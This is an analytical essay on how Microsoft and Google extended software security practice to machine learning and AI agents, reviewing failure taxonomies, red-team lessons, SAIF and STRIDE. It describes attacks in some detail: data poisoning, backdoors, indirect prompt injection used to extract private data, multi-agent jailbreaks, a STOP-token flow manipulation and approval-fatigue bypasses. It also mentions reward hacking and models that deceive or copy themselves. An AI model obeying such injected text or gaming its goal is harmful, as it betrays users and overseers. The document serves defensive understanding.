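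The company has since applied the same reasoning to memory errors such as the buffer overrun. Google's *Secure by Design* (2024) notes that Anderson's panel had reported such errors in 1972 and that programmers were still making them half a century later. Languages such as Java, Go and Rust prevent most of them automatically, but much important software is written in C and C++, which leave programmers responsible for avoiding them. Google's *Combating AI-driven threats* (2026) still argues for changing how companies develop software, because nobody can patch by hand fast enough when attackers use AI to find thousands of flaws in minutes.

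### Expecting people and components to fail

Kern's 2024 paper extends this idea from programmers to everyone who uses software. He argues that when people keep making the same dangerous mistake, the design is usually at fault. He compares such a design to an extension cord with a plug on both ends. The cord would work, but anyone who connected it to the wall first would be holding live metal prongs, and a warning label wouldn't help much.

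He includes mistakes that involve no attacker. One of his examples is Gmail's address autocomplete, which prevents typos from sending messages to the wrong person, though it can also suggest the wrong person with the same first name. Google's security engineers were therefore thinking about accidents well before the company published guidance on agents.

Kern is also wary of asking users to make security decisions. Browsers used to show a warning when a website couldn't prove its identity, and many people clicked through it without being able to judge the danger. Chrome now hides the option to continue, so that experts can still find it but an attacker will have more trouble talking an ordinary user into using it. The experience with these warnings is a reason to be cautious about any safeguard that depends on a user's approval, including the confirmation prompts agents show before they act.

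Adkins, Beyer and colleagues (2020) describe Google's wider practice in *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, whose title reflects their view that security and reliability belong together. In the chapter on least privilege, Google's engineers argue that even trusted colleagues need limits on their access, because people mistype commands, fall for phishing emails and have their accounts taken over. They recommend designing systems so that these mistakes and attacks do little or no damage. Saltzer and Schroeder had justified least privilege in much the same way.

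Google applies the rule to the engineers who run its live services. Under a set of practices called Zero Touch Prod, either trusted automation normally makes a change to a live system or trusted software checks the change first. If an engineer types a command that would shut down the wrong servers, the software can block it. In an emergency she can override these controls, but the system records what she does.

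Defense in depth applies the same expectation of failure to software. Kern describes how a browser protects someone who has clicked on a malicious link. It keeps each website separate, so the malicious page can't read an open Gmail tab, and it has further barriers in case one component has a flaw. If the page tricks the user into downloading a file, Google's Chrome OS won't let that file run without restrictions. Gmail's filters may already have caught the email that contained the link, but Kern admits that these filters, like any heuristic, can't be completely accurate, especially against an attack aimed at a particular person. Google values defenses that rely on judgment, but it doesn't want a user's safety to depend on them alone.

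These protections are of little use if an attacker can alter the software before anyone installs it. In an attack revealed in 2020, hackers broke into the systems that SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, used to build its products, and added malicious code to updates that the company then sent to thousands of customers. In June 2021 Google published SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that grades how well a software producer guards against this kind of tampering. Its central idea is provenance, a record of which source code went into a program and which system built it. At the higher levels, the build system signs the record, so a customer's computer can check it and refuse a program whose record is missing or wrong.

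SLSA drew on Google's own practice. For sensitive jobs, Google's data centers typically run a program only if a trusted system built it from code that a second person had reviewed. Provenance shows where a program came from, but the program may still have flaws that the reviewer missed.

### What elimination requires

BeyondCorp, the query types and SLSA all make secure behavior the default and enforce it with ordinary software. Kern gives another example from web services, where every request needs a permission check. When programmers each write their own checks, one forgotten check leaves a vulnerability, and reviewers must reread all the code for every release. A shared framework can instead apply the check before a request reaches any programmer's code, so reviewers need to inspect only the framework.

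This works because engineers can specify what the framework should do and check that it does. The book's chapter on understandable design recommends keeping systems simple enough that "principled (but still informal) arguments" can show that an invariant holds. Google doesn't usually attempt a full mathematical proof. Anderson's demand for a monitor small enough to test completely was stricter, but the reasoning is similar.

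The parameterized query depends on specification more than any other example here. SQL has an exact grammar, and the database takes commands and values through separate channels. A language model has neither an exact grammar nor separate channels, so engineers can't specify that it will never act on a stranger's email. Even so, Google's Secure AI Framework later compared prompt injection with SQL injection.

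Engineers can still specify much of the software around the model. For example, the rule that a user must confirm any attachment going outside the company is an invariant in Kern's sense, and a programmer could enforce it with a few lines of ordinary code, whatever text the model produces. No such rule can ensure that the email goes to the right Mike, because that depends on which Mike the user had in mind.

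## 2018 to early 2025: both companies extend their methods to machine learning

A machine learning system gets its behavior from examples. To build a spam filter, engineers train a model on thousands of emails that people have sorted, and the model finds patterns that separate spam from other mail. Programmers don't write those patterns down, so reviewers can't check them line by line the way Google's experts could check their sanitizer. Training on examples also makes a new kind of attack possible. A spammer who gets enough of his own messages into the training data, marked as harmless, can change what the filter lets through without touching its code.

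Microsoft officially established its AI Red Team in 2018, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). The team grew out of the company's existing red teams and at first looked mainly for ordinary security flaws and inputs that would make a model misclassify something. In February 2019 Microsoft announced a research paper on securing AI, with a strong focus on "protecting algorithms, data, and services". The company warned that models mostly can't tell malicious input from harmless but unusual input. It also pointed out that attackers don't need to break into a dataset if anyone may contribute to it.

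### Seventeen ways to fail

That November Microsoft published three connected documents. *Solving the challenge of securing AI and machine learning systems* explained that people working on threats to these systems had no common terms for them. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), by a team from Microsoft and Harvard, supplied some. It listed 11 intentional failures, which an attacker causes, and six unintentional ones, in which the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

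Poisoning is an intentional failure in which an attacker corrupts the training data. The paper cites an experiment on a model that predicted doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. When researchers made 8 per cent of the training data malicious, the predicted dose changed by about 75 per cent for half the patients.

The six unintentional failures need no attacker:

- **Reward hacking:** a system that learns by trial and error pursues the score its designers wrote down, which differs from what they wanted.
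- **Side effects:** a robot rewarded only for moving a box knocks over a vase in its path.
- **Distributional shift:** programs that had learned to avoid lava in a simulation failed when researchers moved the lava slightly.
- **Natural adversarial examples:** an input that nobody has altered happens to fool the model.
- **Common corruption:** fog or a change in brightness makes an image recognition system less accurate.
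- **Incomplete testing:** a team prepares for doctored stop signs and forgets that the wind can knock a sign down.

Siva Kumar and colleagues tried out the taxonomy with teams across Microsoft and 23 outside partners. They noticed that developers and lawyers kept translating the new failures into familiar ones, such as data theft. To discourage this, they recorded for each attack whether the attacker breaks the usual rules of access. In seven of the 11 attacks, the attacker does not. For example, researchers copied a model that predicted credit risk by sending it 1,150 queries in under ten minutes. Each query was legitimate, so Anderson's reference monitor would have allowed them all. Access checks, which were central to the security tradition, gave little protection against such attacks.

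Microsoft's 2019 list of machine learning failures matched each attack to a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. For every unintentional failure, it gave "safety of the system" instead. Bryan and colleagues later used the same two words, security and safety, as the main headings of their 2025 taxonomy of agent failures, which Microsoft presents as a continuation of the 2019 work. People outside the company also used the 2019 list. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) refers readers to it for the 11 kinds of attack and also discusses reward hacking and side effects.

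### What Microsoft kept from STRIDE

The second document, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), is a supplement to the SDL for use in security design reviews. It gives most of the 11 attacks a "traditional parallel", a severity and some countermeasures.

| Attack | Example | Traditional parallel | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Noise added to an X-ray image changes the model's reading from normal to abnormal | Elevation of privilege or denial of service | Critical or important |
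| Poisoning | Attackers submit antivirus software as malware, so that a model learns to block it | A compromised machine inside the network, or denial of service | Critical or important |
| Model inversion | An attacker reconstructs faces from a facial recognition model | Information disclosure | Important; critical for personal data |
| Membership inference | An attacker works out whether a patient's record was in the training data | Data privacy | None, because the privacy team would respond |
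| Model stealing | An attacker copies a model by querying it | Tampering (read-only) or information disclosure | Important or moderate |
| Reprogramming | An attacker makes an image classifier count squares | Abuse of a service | Important to critical |
| Physical adversarial example | Specially patterned glasses fool facial recognition | Elevation of privilege or running code remotely | Critical |
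| Malicious provider recovering data | A supplier's algorithm lets it recover the customer's training data | Information disclosure | Important or moderate |
| Supply chain attack | An attacker tampers with a popular model that others download | A compromised outside component | Critical |
| Backdoor | A supplier trains a model to read a stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit | A compromised security component or software update | Critical |
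| Exploiting software dependencies | A bug in ordinary image-handling software lets an attacker in | A web server flaw or compromised open-source software | Up to critical |

Marshall and colleagues never name STRIDE, but four of its six threats, all except spoofing and repudiation, appear among their parallels. Some of the parallels are strained. The guide compares certain perturbation attacks to elevation of privilege because the attacker "is now in control of your model", but it also acknowledges, in its general description of these attacks, that they needn't involve an access violation or a gain in privilege. An attacker who gets a wrong answer out of a model still has only the rights of an ordinary user. Marshall and colleagues put a question mark after their comparison for model stealing.

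The guide mainly adds advice about trust boundaries. Marshall and colleagues told teams to include training data in their threat models and to assume that both the data and its supplier were compromised. They considered poisoning the greatest security threat to machine learning at the time, because there was no standard way to detect or prevent it. They therefore told reviewers to ask, "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" Reviewers were also to ask which of the model's actions could harm customers, and whether outsiders could misuse the model through a service built on top of it.

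Another question was whether the team had defined well-formed input and how it handled anything else. Checking input this way prevents buffer overruns, and it works for a model that expects, say, an image of a certain size. It is much less useful for a language model, because a stranger's email asking an assistant to forward a contract is also well-formed input.

Adam Shostack, who had earlier written about STRIDE at Microsoft, welcomed the documents but found several faults in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020). According to the taxonomy, someone who alters an X-ray needs no special privileges. Shostack replied that the attacker in the system he pictured would need permission to put the altered image back into the hospital's records, and that altering it was plain tampering. His objection wouldn't apply to an online service that accepts images from anyone, which supports his broader point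 that the authors should have drawn the system they had in mind. But he wouldn't have expected people using STRIDE to discover perturbation attacks without special training.

He also doubted that the advice on trust boundaries was new, since a careful team would already have marked where its training data came from. He worried that the long lists of review questions would encourage teams to leave threat modeling to a security adviser at the end of a project. He was most surprised to find very little about bias, such as models that work worse for some races than for others. Three of the eight questions about harm to customers concerned trolling or bad publicity, a focus he attributed to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post offensive messages.

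The third document adapted the SDL bug bar to machine learning. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) based it on the same taxonomy but limited it to "intentional/malicious behaviors" that would lead to a security incident or a fix, so it gave the six unintentional failures no severity grade. The practical reason was that security staff may have no quick fix for a robot that knocks over vases. Shostack also acknowledged that Microsoft might deal with bias elsewhere in its process. But Siva Kumar and colleagues reported that all Microsoft engineers building machine learning systems now had a threat model to apply before release, and that threat model covered only attacks. The procedures thus narrowed the taxonomy's broad definition of failure, much as the SDL had narrowed the 1999 definition of a threat.

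### How ready other organisations were

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 other organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) to find out how they protected their models. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees. Ten of the 28 worked in cybersecurity, five in healthcare and four in government, and the rest ranged from banking to food processing. At each one, the researchers spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. All 28 organisations knew the SDL and had fairly mature machine learning projects.

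Only three of the 28 organisations said that they secured their machine learning systems against attacks. The paper's introduction reports that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools, but its results section gives 22 out of 25, because three government organisations didn't answer the question satisfactorily. The introduction apparently counts those three as unprepared. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) repeated the higher figure without mentioning the three unsatisfactory answers.

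Only five had a working knowledge of such attacks, and only six were willing to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst was more worried about phishing and malware and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that the popular machine learning toolkits were already secure because large companies had released them. When the researchers asked which attack would hurt most, ten organisations chose poisoning and six chose model stealing. (The answers add up to 29, although each organisation was supposed to choose only one.)

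The sample was small, mostly American and European, and weighted towards organisations that take security seriously. Other organisations were probably even less prepared, which makes the result more worrying. The study can't show whether anyone was ready for accidents, because the researchers deliberately excluded reward hacking, distributional shift and other failures without an attacker.

They used the results to list what the SDL lacked for machine learning, including rules for secure coding, tools for testing models, a way to score flaws and instructions for responding to an attack. They also wanted red teams to attack models. In their scheme, a threat model estimates how much damage an attack would do, and a red team helps show how likely the attack is. They credited Facebook with the industry's first AI red team, although Microsoft dates its own to 2018.

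Security analysts already used ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods kept by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked for a similar catalogue of attacks on machine learning, and one soon followed. In October 2020 Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. MITRE's list of the partners includes IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch and Airbus. The matrix's columns show the successive stages of an attack, as ATT&CK's do. The partners expanded the matrix in 2021 and renamed it MITRE ATLAS, according to a University of South Australia glossary.

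The familiar format made the subject easier for security analysts to learn. Help Net Security's *A new threat matrix outlines attacks against machine learning systems* reported that MITRE also acknowledged that ordinary vulnerabilities belong to particular pieces of software or hardware, while those in machine learning arise from "inherent limitations underlying ML algorithms". A company can't patch the tendency of models to learn from whatever data they receive in the way it can usually patch a faulty web server.

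### Harm to ordinary users

In 2021 Microsoft's AI Red Team focused on application security. After companies began releasing chatbots and image generators to the public, the team spent more of its time on harmful content. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products.

Security staff had no established way to decide what counted as harmful. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the team worked with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI to define categories such as hate speech, violence, self-harm and child abuse material. They based these categories on the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rules for building AI systems, published in 2022. Through the Standard, red teaming came to cover harms that can occur even when a system's data stays confidential, unaltered and available.

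In one operation, the team tested an image generator for gender bias. The testers requested scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender, ran each request 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. In other operations, they played users who were grieving or considering self-harm, to see how a chatbot would respond. None of these scenarios involved an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when someone deliberately extracts it. They criticise most AI safety research for assuming hostile intent.

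The team still describes each operation by its system, actor, methods, weakness and impact, and takes names for the methods from ATT&CK and ATLAS where it can. As a result, the case study of the distressed user lists "Defense Evasion" as a tactic. This is an odd description of a person asking for help, though it may refer to the testers' role-playing.

A bug bar also doesn't suit these harms. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that engineers can usually reproduce a security flaw, explain it and judge how serious it is. When a language model gives a harmful answer, they may not know how often it will recur, why the model gave it or whether everyone would consider it harmful. Repeating the request 50 times helps them estimate how often the answer recurs, but doesn't help with the other two questions.

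### Eight lessons and an optimistic comparison

The paper sets out eight lessons from this work, and several restate older security advice. Testers should start from the damage a system could do in its setting and work backwards to ways of causing it. They should attack the whole product, because the model is only one part. One video-processing service, for example, had a serious vulnerability because it used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. The remedy was the conventional one of updating FFmpeg and isolating it from the network.

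Simple attacks often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. One model that accepted text and images usually refused to help with illegal activities when the testers asked in text, but often complied when they wrote the instructions on an image. In another test, the testers used prompts in a language with little training data to identify an application's internal functions. They then used an indirect prompt injection to make the application write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. Testing the model alone would have missed most of these steps.

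The other lessons are that testers need both automated tools and human judgment, that red teaming and standard benchmarks can't replace each other, and that the work never ends. Microsoft built an open-source tool, PyRIT, to generate attacks and score the answers in bulk, but the team still needed specialists for subjects such as medicine. Feffer and Sinha (2024) were more doubtful about red teaming. Their survey of research and recent industry cases, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, argued that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". Bullwinkel and colleagues don't make that claim. They recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair to make attacks more expensive, and don't expect to stop every attack.

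Their most useful advice for agents is to assume that a language model given untrusted input could produce any output. Engineers must also assume that the model could reveal any private information in its input. Filters and better training reduce these risks but can't eliminate them, so engineers have to put firm limits outside the model, as Anderson put his monitor outside users' programs.

The paper ends more hopefully, predicting that prompt injections, like the buffer overflows of the early 2000s, will be "not eliminated entirely" but "largely mitigated". As with buffer overflows, several imperfect defenses can make prompt injection much harder. However, an exact check on length prevents a buffer overflow, and nobody has an equivalent rule for telling a harmless sentence from one that will hijack a model. The decline of buffer overflows is therefore weak evidence about how soon, or how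 far, prompt injection will decline.

### Google's Secure AI Framework

Google published the Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in June 2023 and said it had modeled the framework on its software security practices, such as reviewing, testing and controlling the supply chain. Google cited SLSA and BeyondCorp as earlier examples of its methods spreading through the industry. SAIF has six elements, and Google's *Secure AI Framework Approach* explains how an organisation might apply them.

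The first element extends existing protections to AI. An organisation that already encrypts its data and restricts access to it can protect a model from theft in the same way. It should also keep track of where its training data came from, as SLSA does for source code. Google used SQL injection as an example, and suggested that organisations could "adapt mitigations, such as input sanitization and limiting" to defend better against prompt injection.

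Google's suggestion to sanitize prompts was surprising, because it had dealt with SQL injection by keeping commands and values apart rather than sanitizing input. A prompt filter has to recognize instructions in ordinary language, and "please forward the contract" may be an attack in one email and a reasonable request in another. Google claimed only that sanitizing would help, which is fair, but the comparison with SQL injection may lead readers to think that prompt injection has a similarly reliable solution.

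Security teams already watch their networks for intruders. Under the second element, they should also watch what goes into and comes out of AI models for signs of attack, and plan for incidents they haven't handled before, such as hateful or biased output. The third element extends the automation of security work. Google suggests using AI to analyse malicious software quickly and draft a rule for detecting it, but wants people to make important decisions because AI systems can be biased or wrong.

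The fourth element is the closest to Kern's approach. Google wanted to build protections into the platforms that many AI applications share, such as Vertex AI, its cloud service for developing them, so that each team wouldn't have to create its own. It advised other organisations to reduce the number of overlapping tools and security frameworks they use. But none of the six elements makes a whole class of flaw impossible the way Google's query types had.

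For the fifth, organisations continually test their defenses, using red team exercises and other methods, and improve them based on the results. Lipner and Howard had similarly wanted Microsoft's teams to learn from each reported flaw. With AI, engineers can also add newly discovered attacks to the model's training data so that the model itself learns from them.

The last element applies ordinary business risk management. An organisation lists its models, works out what each one does and protects it accordingly. A model that helps with decisions about healthcare or finance will probably need stronger protection than one used in marketing.

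### The Risk Map and the Coalition for Secure AI

The 2023 framework described the kind of programme organisations should run but gave them little help in finding particular dangers. Google later added a Risk Assessment and the SAIF Risk Map, which links risks to controls and to the companies responsible for them. An unofficial summary, hackidle's *Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF)*, lists input validation as a control for prompt injection that both model creators and companies that build models into products should apply. Dividing responsibility this way matters because a company that rents a model can't retrain it but can restrict what its own application does with the output.

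*SAIF in the real world*, by Chuvakin and Stone, divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, application and model, and uses three examples to show why the same attack can matter more in one product than in another. The first is an internal chatbot that explains company procedures to new employees. The second is a public chatbot, where prompt injection is a greater risk because anyone on the internet can use it. The third is a customer service agent that can cancel orders and buy replacements. They consider the agent the riskiest because an injected instruction can have consequences in the real world, and advise organisations to assess at the outset whether it has too much access or freedom to act.

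In 2024 Google also co-founded the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards organisation OASIS Open. The coalition's early work covered the AI supply chain, the governance of AI security risks and the use of AI by defenders. Google had already made SLSA a joint effort with other organisations. It said of both SLSA and SAIF that such frameworks need a community to succeed in the long term.

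### Lists, controls and the model as an asset

Microsoft's and Google's best-known work from these years differs only in emphasis, with Microsoft producing a series of lists and Google a programme of controls. This fits their histories, since STRIDE was a checklist and Google had put its effort into shared platforms. Microsoft's threat modeling guide also suggests countermeasures for most of the attacks it lists, and a later Microsoft framework for assessing AI security risks helps organisations find gaps in their defenses and track their progress. Google's Risk Map is partly a list of risks.

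Both companies wrote about the model mainly as something to protect. Google named four AI risks when it launched SAIF: theft of the model, poisoning of its training data, prompt injection and extraction of confidential training data. In each case, an outsider attacks the system. Microsoft's 11 intentional failures follow the same pattern, and its risk assessment framework describes threats to "critical AI assets".

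Both companies saw the model as a source of danger as well as an asset. Google's implementation guide warns of offensive content, biased decisions and mistakes, and recommends adding experts in responsible AI and ethics to the team. Microsoft's red team tested products for harm to ordinary users. In these cases the danger comes mostly from what the model tells or shows people, who can still decide what to do about it.

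In reward hacking and side effects, the system itself acts on its surroundings and does damage while pursuing the goal it was given. Siva Kumar and colleagues included both in 2019, with examples from games, simulations and an imagined cleaning robot. But Microsoft's threat modeling guide and bug bar left them out, as did SAIF's launch post. In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues listed among the open questions for future research how a red team should test whether a model can deceive people or copy itself.

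## April 2025: Microsoft's list of how agents fail

Microsoft's 2019 guides dealt mostly with models that classify or predict. By April 2025, when its AI Red Team published a taxonomy of agent failures, companies were building systems that could send email, delete records and pass work to one another. Bryan and colleagues tried to list the failures of agents already in use and of agents that companies were still planning.

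### How the red team compiled the list

The team first interviewed people outside Microsoft who were building agents or software frameworks for them. It then consulted groups inside the company, including researchers, the Office of Responsible AI, the center that responds to reported security flaws and several teams with their own agents. It started from the World Economic Forum's definition of agents as autonomous systems that sense and act on their environment to achieve goals. This definition covers both a simple assistant that follows fixed steps when a user clicks a button and a group of agents that watch for events and decide for themselves what to do.

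Because these systems differ so much, Bryan and colleagues looked for failures in five abilities that most agents have to some degree: acting independently, observing their surroundings, changing them, remembering, and working with other agents. Their example is a system that investigates security alerts. One of its agents studies threat reports, another examines individual computers, and a third analyses malware. Together they decide which incidents human analysts should see first. Bryan and colleagues show this system in a data flow diagram, the kind of drawing Microsoft's threat modelers work from.

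The team then reviewed existing agents by trying to make them fail, reading their code and threat models, and asking security and responsible AI specialists for their views. For future agents, it relied on published research and conversations with the researchers designing them.

Microsoft's announcement puts these steps in a different order, starting with red teaming of the company's own agents and ending with outside interviews to "polish" the result. The difference matters because a failure testers have caused in a working system is better evidence than one someone suggested in an interview. Neither account gives the number of interviews or tests, and the entries don't indicate which failures the team had seen itself. The only experiment with published results is the one on the email assistant's memory.

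### Stated and inferred roots

Bryan and colleagues say their work builds on the red team's experience of testing generative AI, Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) and its Responsible AI Standard. The link to the red team's experience is the strongest. They cite a January 2025 paper on that experience by Bullwinkel and colleagues, which had already divided the impacts of AI failures into security and safety. All 26 of that paper's authors are also credited on the taxonomy.

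The taxonomy mentions the SDL only in passing. Microsoft's announcement recommends that engineers use the taxonomy while designing an agent, to supplement the SDL and the threat modeling they already do.

Bryan and colleagues never mention STRIDE, so its influence is at most indirect. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a guide to one of the SDL's steps, describes STRIDE as a common way to enumerate threats. Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* says the company's engineers use STRIDE's six categories to find flaws in designs. Since the red team reviewed threat models and wrote about trust boundaries, its members very probably knew STRIDE well. But nothing in the taxonomy suggests that they went through the six categories to find their 27 failures.

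Bryan and colleagues don't mention Trustworthy Computing either. Its only clear connection to the taxonomy is that it led Microsoft to create the SDL.

### Twenty-seven failures in four groups

The taxonomy classifies each failure as either security or safety, and as either novel or existing. A security failure is a loss of the agent's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A safety failure affects the responsible use of AI and typically harms users or society, for instance when a biased system gives one group worse service. Novel failures are unique to agents, while existing failures also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

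| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel** | Agent compromise (an attacker takes control of an existing agent); agent injection; agent impersonation; agent flow manipulation; agent provisioning poisoning (tampering with the way a system sets up new agents); multi-agent jailbreaks | Harmful content in messages between agents; unequal treatment of people who share an agent; loss of an organisation's own knowledge; prioritization of the task over people's safety |
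| **Existing** | XPIA; excessive agency; incorrect permissions; insufficient isolation (the agent can reach systems outside its task); memory poisoning and theft; targeted knowledge base poisoning; human-in-the-loop bypass; compromised or malicious tools; resource exhaustion; loss of data provenance (the system loses track of where data came from) | Hallucinations; misinterpretation of instructions; bias amplification; parasocial relationships (unhealthy attachment to an agent); user impersonation (an agent passes as a person); insufficient transparency and accountability; insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent |

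The six novel security failures mainly concern systems with several agents. In agent injection, an attacker adds his own agents to the system. If the system makes decisions by vote, he might add ten that always vote the same way. In agent flow manipulation, he changes the order in which agents work or stops them early. In Microsoft's example, a prompt makes one agent end its output with the word STOP, which the surrounding software treats as a signal to finish, so the remaining agents never run. In a multi-agent jailbreak, he uses the agents to assemble a text that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. A filter that checks the user's message for known jailbreaks won't catch it, because the complete text first appears in the output of the second-to-last agent.

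Novelty is a poor guide to importance in Microsoft's list. Bryan and colleagues classed XPIA (indirect prompt injection) as an existing failure, although they saw it as potentially the most serious one on the list. The press article *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025) emphasised the ten novel failures.

Many of the existing security failures are old attacks on systems that can now do more. In an example of targeted knowledge base poisoning, an agent helps write performance reviews using feedback from an employee's coworkers. The company hasn't properly restricted who can add to this feedback, so the employee adds glowing comments about himself and gets a better review.

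The safety failures are more varied. An agent managing calendars for staff around the world favors those in the United States because nobody has told it how to balance people's needs, so everyone else gets meetings at bad hours. A company hands its financial records to an agent, but the agent's supplier goes out of business and none of the company's staff remember how to do the accounts. A lonely user falls in love with a personalized agent and grieves when an update resets its personality.

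Two entries describe failures of the same safeguard, a person's approval of an agent's action. In "human-in-the-loop bypass", a security failure, an attacker makes the agent request approval so many times that the tired user accepts everything, including the action the attacker wants. In "insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent", a safety failure, the agent asks to send an email without telling the user who will receive it or what it contains. The user agrees, and a sensitive document goes to the wrong people. Both failures can expose confidential information, but only the first involves an attacker.

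The rest of the list mostly follows this pattern. Someone deliberately abuses the system in the sample scenarios for 14 of the 16 security entries, but in none of those for the 11 safety entries. The definitions divide failures by what is lost or who is harmed, but in practice Bryan and colleagues divided them largely by whether there was an attacker.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Bryan and colleagues call their method a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). ASQ's *FMEA*, an introduction from a society of quality professionals, traces the method to the US military in the 1940s. A team from different parts of an organisation first lists what each part of a product or process is supposed to do. The team then identifies how each function could fail (the failure modes), the consequences (the effects) and the causes.

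The email assistant's memory, for example, is supposed to hold facts that help it answer later messages. One failure mode is that it also stores a stranger's instruction. A possible effect is that the assistant forwards confidential mail, and one cause of the failure is that nobody checks what goes into the memory.

In the classical method, the team then scores each failure on three scales, usually from 1 to 10. Severity measures how bad the effect is, occurrence measures how often the failure is likely to happen, and detection measures how hard it is to notice in time. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and the team deals with the highest numbers first. Suppose the team scores the poisoned memory 9 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 8 for detection, which gives 288. An email sent to the wrong Mike, scored 6, 6 and 8, also gets 288, even though the poisoned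 memory is rarer and more serious.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber describe this problem in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (2012), a study of two English hospitals. They also object to multiplying the scores, because the scores only rank failures. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of three such scores has no clear meaning.

The same study tested whether FMEA teams find the failures that matter. At each hospital, a team of staff analysed how colleagues prescribed, gave and monitored two antibiotics. Shebl and colleagues compared the results with 22 incidents from three years of the hospitals' own reports. Nine were of kinds neither team had listed, and seven of those were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure. The sample was small and hospital staff don't report every mistake. Still, if people who handled these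 drugs every day overlooked such a common failure, a team listing the failures of agents that don't exist yet will probably overlook more.

### What the taxonomy took from FMEA

Microsoft's published taxonomy has no scores for severity, occurrence or detection. Bryan and colleagues make a few comparisons, saying for example that impersonating an agent will probably do less damage than compromising one, but they don't rank the full list. An engineer with limited time therefore can't use it to decide whether to work on memory poisoning or parasocial relationships. Microsoft's bug bars, by contrast, gave each kind of security flaw a grade.

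It makes sense to leave scores out of a general list, because the severity of a failure depends on the agent. A poisoned memory matters far more in an assistant that can send mail than in one that recommends films. In early 2025, nobody had enough experience with agents to estimate how often each failure would occur, either. Given the hospital study's criticisms, the missing numbers may not be a great loss. The product team could still score the failures itself, since it knows what its agent can access.

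The analysis of effects is also less detailed than the method's name suggests. Bryan and colleagues define eight possible effects, including harm to users, bad decisions and loss of trust. They list effects only for the ten novel failures, and they give all six novel security failures the same six effects. For the 17 existing failures, they explain why agents increase the risk. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a fuller version, AI-FMEA, that links each failure to its typical causes, signs that might help engineers notice it and controls that could limit it. Those signs would probably be more useful to someone running an agent than another general effect.

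Classical FMEA is awkward for studying attacks because it normally considers one failure at a time and assumes that everything else is working. An attacker looks for failures to combine, and often nothing has to break. When an email assistant stores an instruction, recalls it and forwards a message, its memory and mail tool have both worked as designed. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls the method fairly reductive because it divides a system into components and examines each separately. Bryan and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by including failures that arise between agents and by noting that XPIA can lead to other failures.

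FMEA users start with what a part should do and consider any way it might fail to do it, whether or not an attacker is involved. Microsoft's threat modeling guide, by contrast, tells engineers to "think like an attacker", and a well-written threat in that guide describes who exploits the weakness and what that person does. An agent that misunderstands its user is hard to describe that way. Choosing FMEA therefore probably helped the red team treat accidents as failures in their own right, although the team's earlier work on ordinary users had already moved in that direction.

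### STRIDE applied to the email assistant

A team that examined an email assistant using only STRIDE could have found many of the failures on Microsoft's list. The following comparison is an interpretation and doesn't come from Microsoft. It assumes that a second agent checks the assistant's outgoing mail.

| STRIDE threat | What could happen | Closest entry in the taxonomy | Where Microsoft put it |
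|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A malicious agent takes the checking agent's name and receives the mail meant for it | Agent impersonation | Security |
| Tampering | A stranger's email plants an instruction in the assistant's memory | Memory poisoning | Security |
| Repudiation | The assistant sends a contract and no record shows who asked for it | Insufficient transparency and accountability | Safety |
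| Information disclosure | The assistant leaks the contract to someone with no right to see it | None exactly; XPIA, incorrect permissions and loss of data provenance can all cause it | Security |
| Denial of service | A crafted message makes the assistant call the checking agent 100,000 times | Resource exhaustion | Security |
| Elevation of privilege | A junior employee gets the assistant to show him files that he isn't allowed to open | Incorrect permissions | Security |

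All six threats have a reasonable match, so STRIDE is still useful for agents. It fits prompt injection least well. An injected email can lead to a leak, a poisoned memory or a flood of requests, so a team using STRIDE would record it under several headings. Because STRIDE describes what an attacker achieves, a team wouldn't learn from it alone that the assistant may obey a sentence in a stranger's email, which is what the team most needs to know.

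The taxonomy's placement of missing records is the most surprising, because STRIDE treats them as a security problem. In the taxonomy's example, a company uses an agent to help decide its annual rewards, and employees who think the decisions were discriminatory sue. The company can't explain how the agent reached those decisions because it kept no record. Rose-Hulman's *STRIDE*, which reproduces definitions from Adam Shostack's textbook on threat modeling, notes that a person who denies responsibility may be honest or lying, and that designers should consider what evidence they will have.

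Bryan and colleagues may have made the change because they thought of the example in terms of fairness to employees, which belongs to responsible AI. Microsoft's narrower definition of security is a less likely explanation. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* lists six properties that a secure system should have, one for each STRIDE threat. The 2025 definition includes only confidentiality, integrity and availability, so it omits non-repudiation, the property that records protect. But it also omits authentication and authorization, and Bryan and colleagues still put impersonation and incorrect permissions under security.

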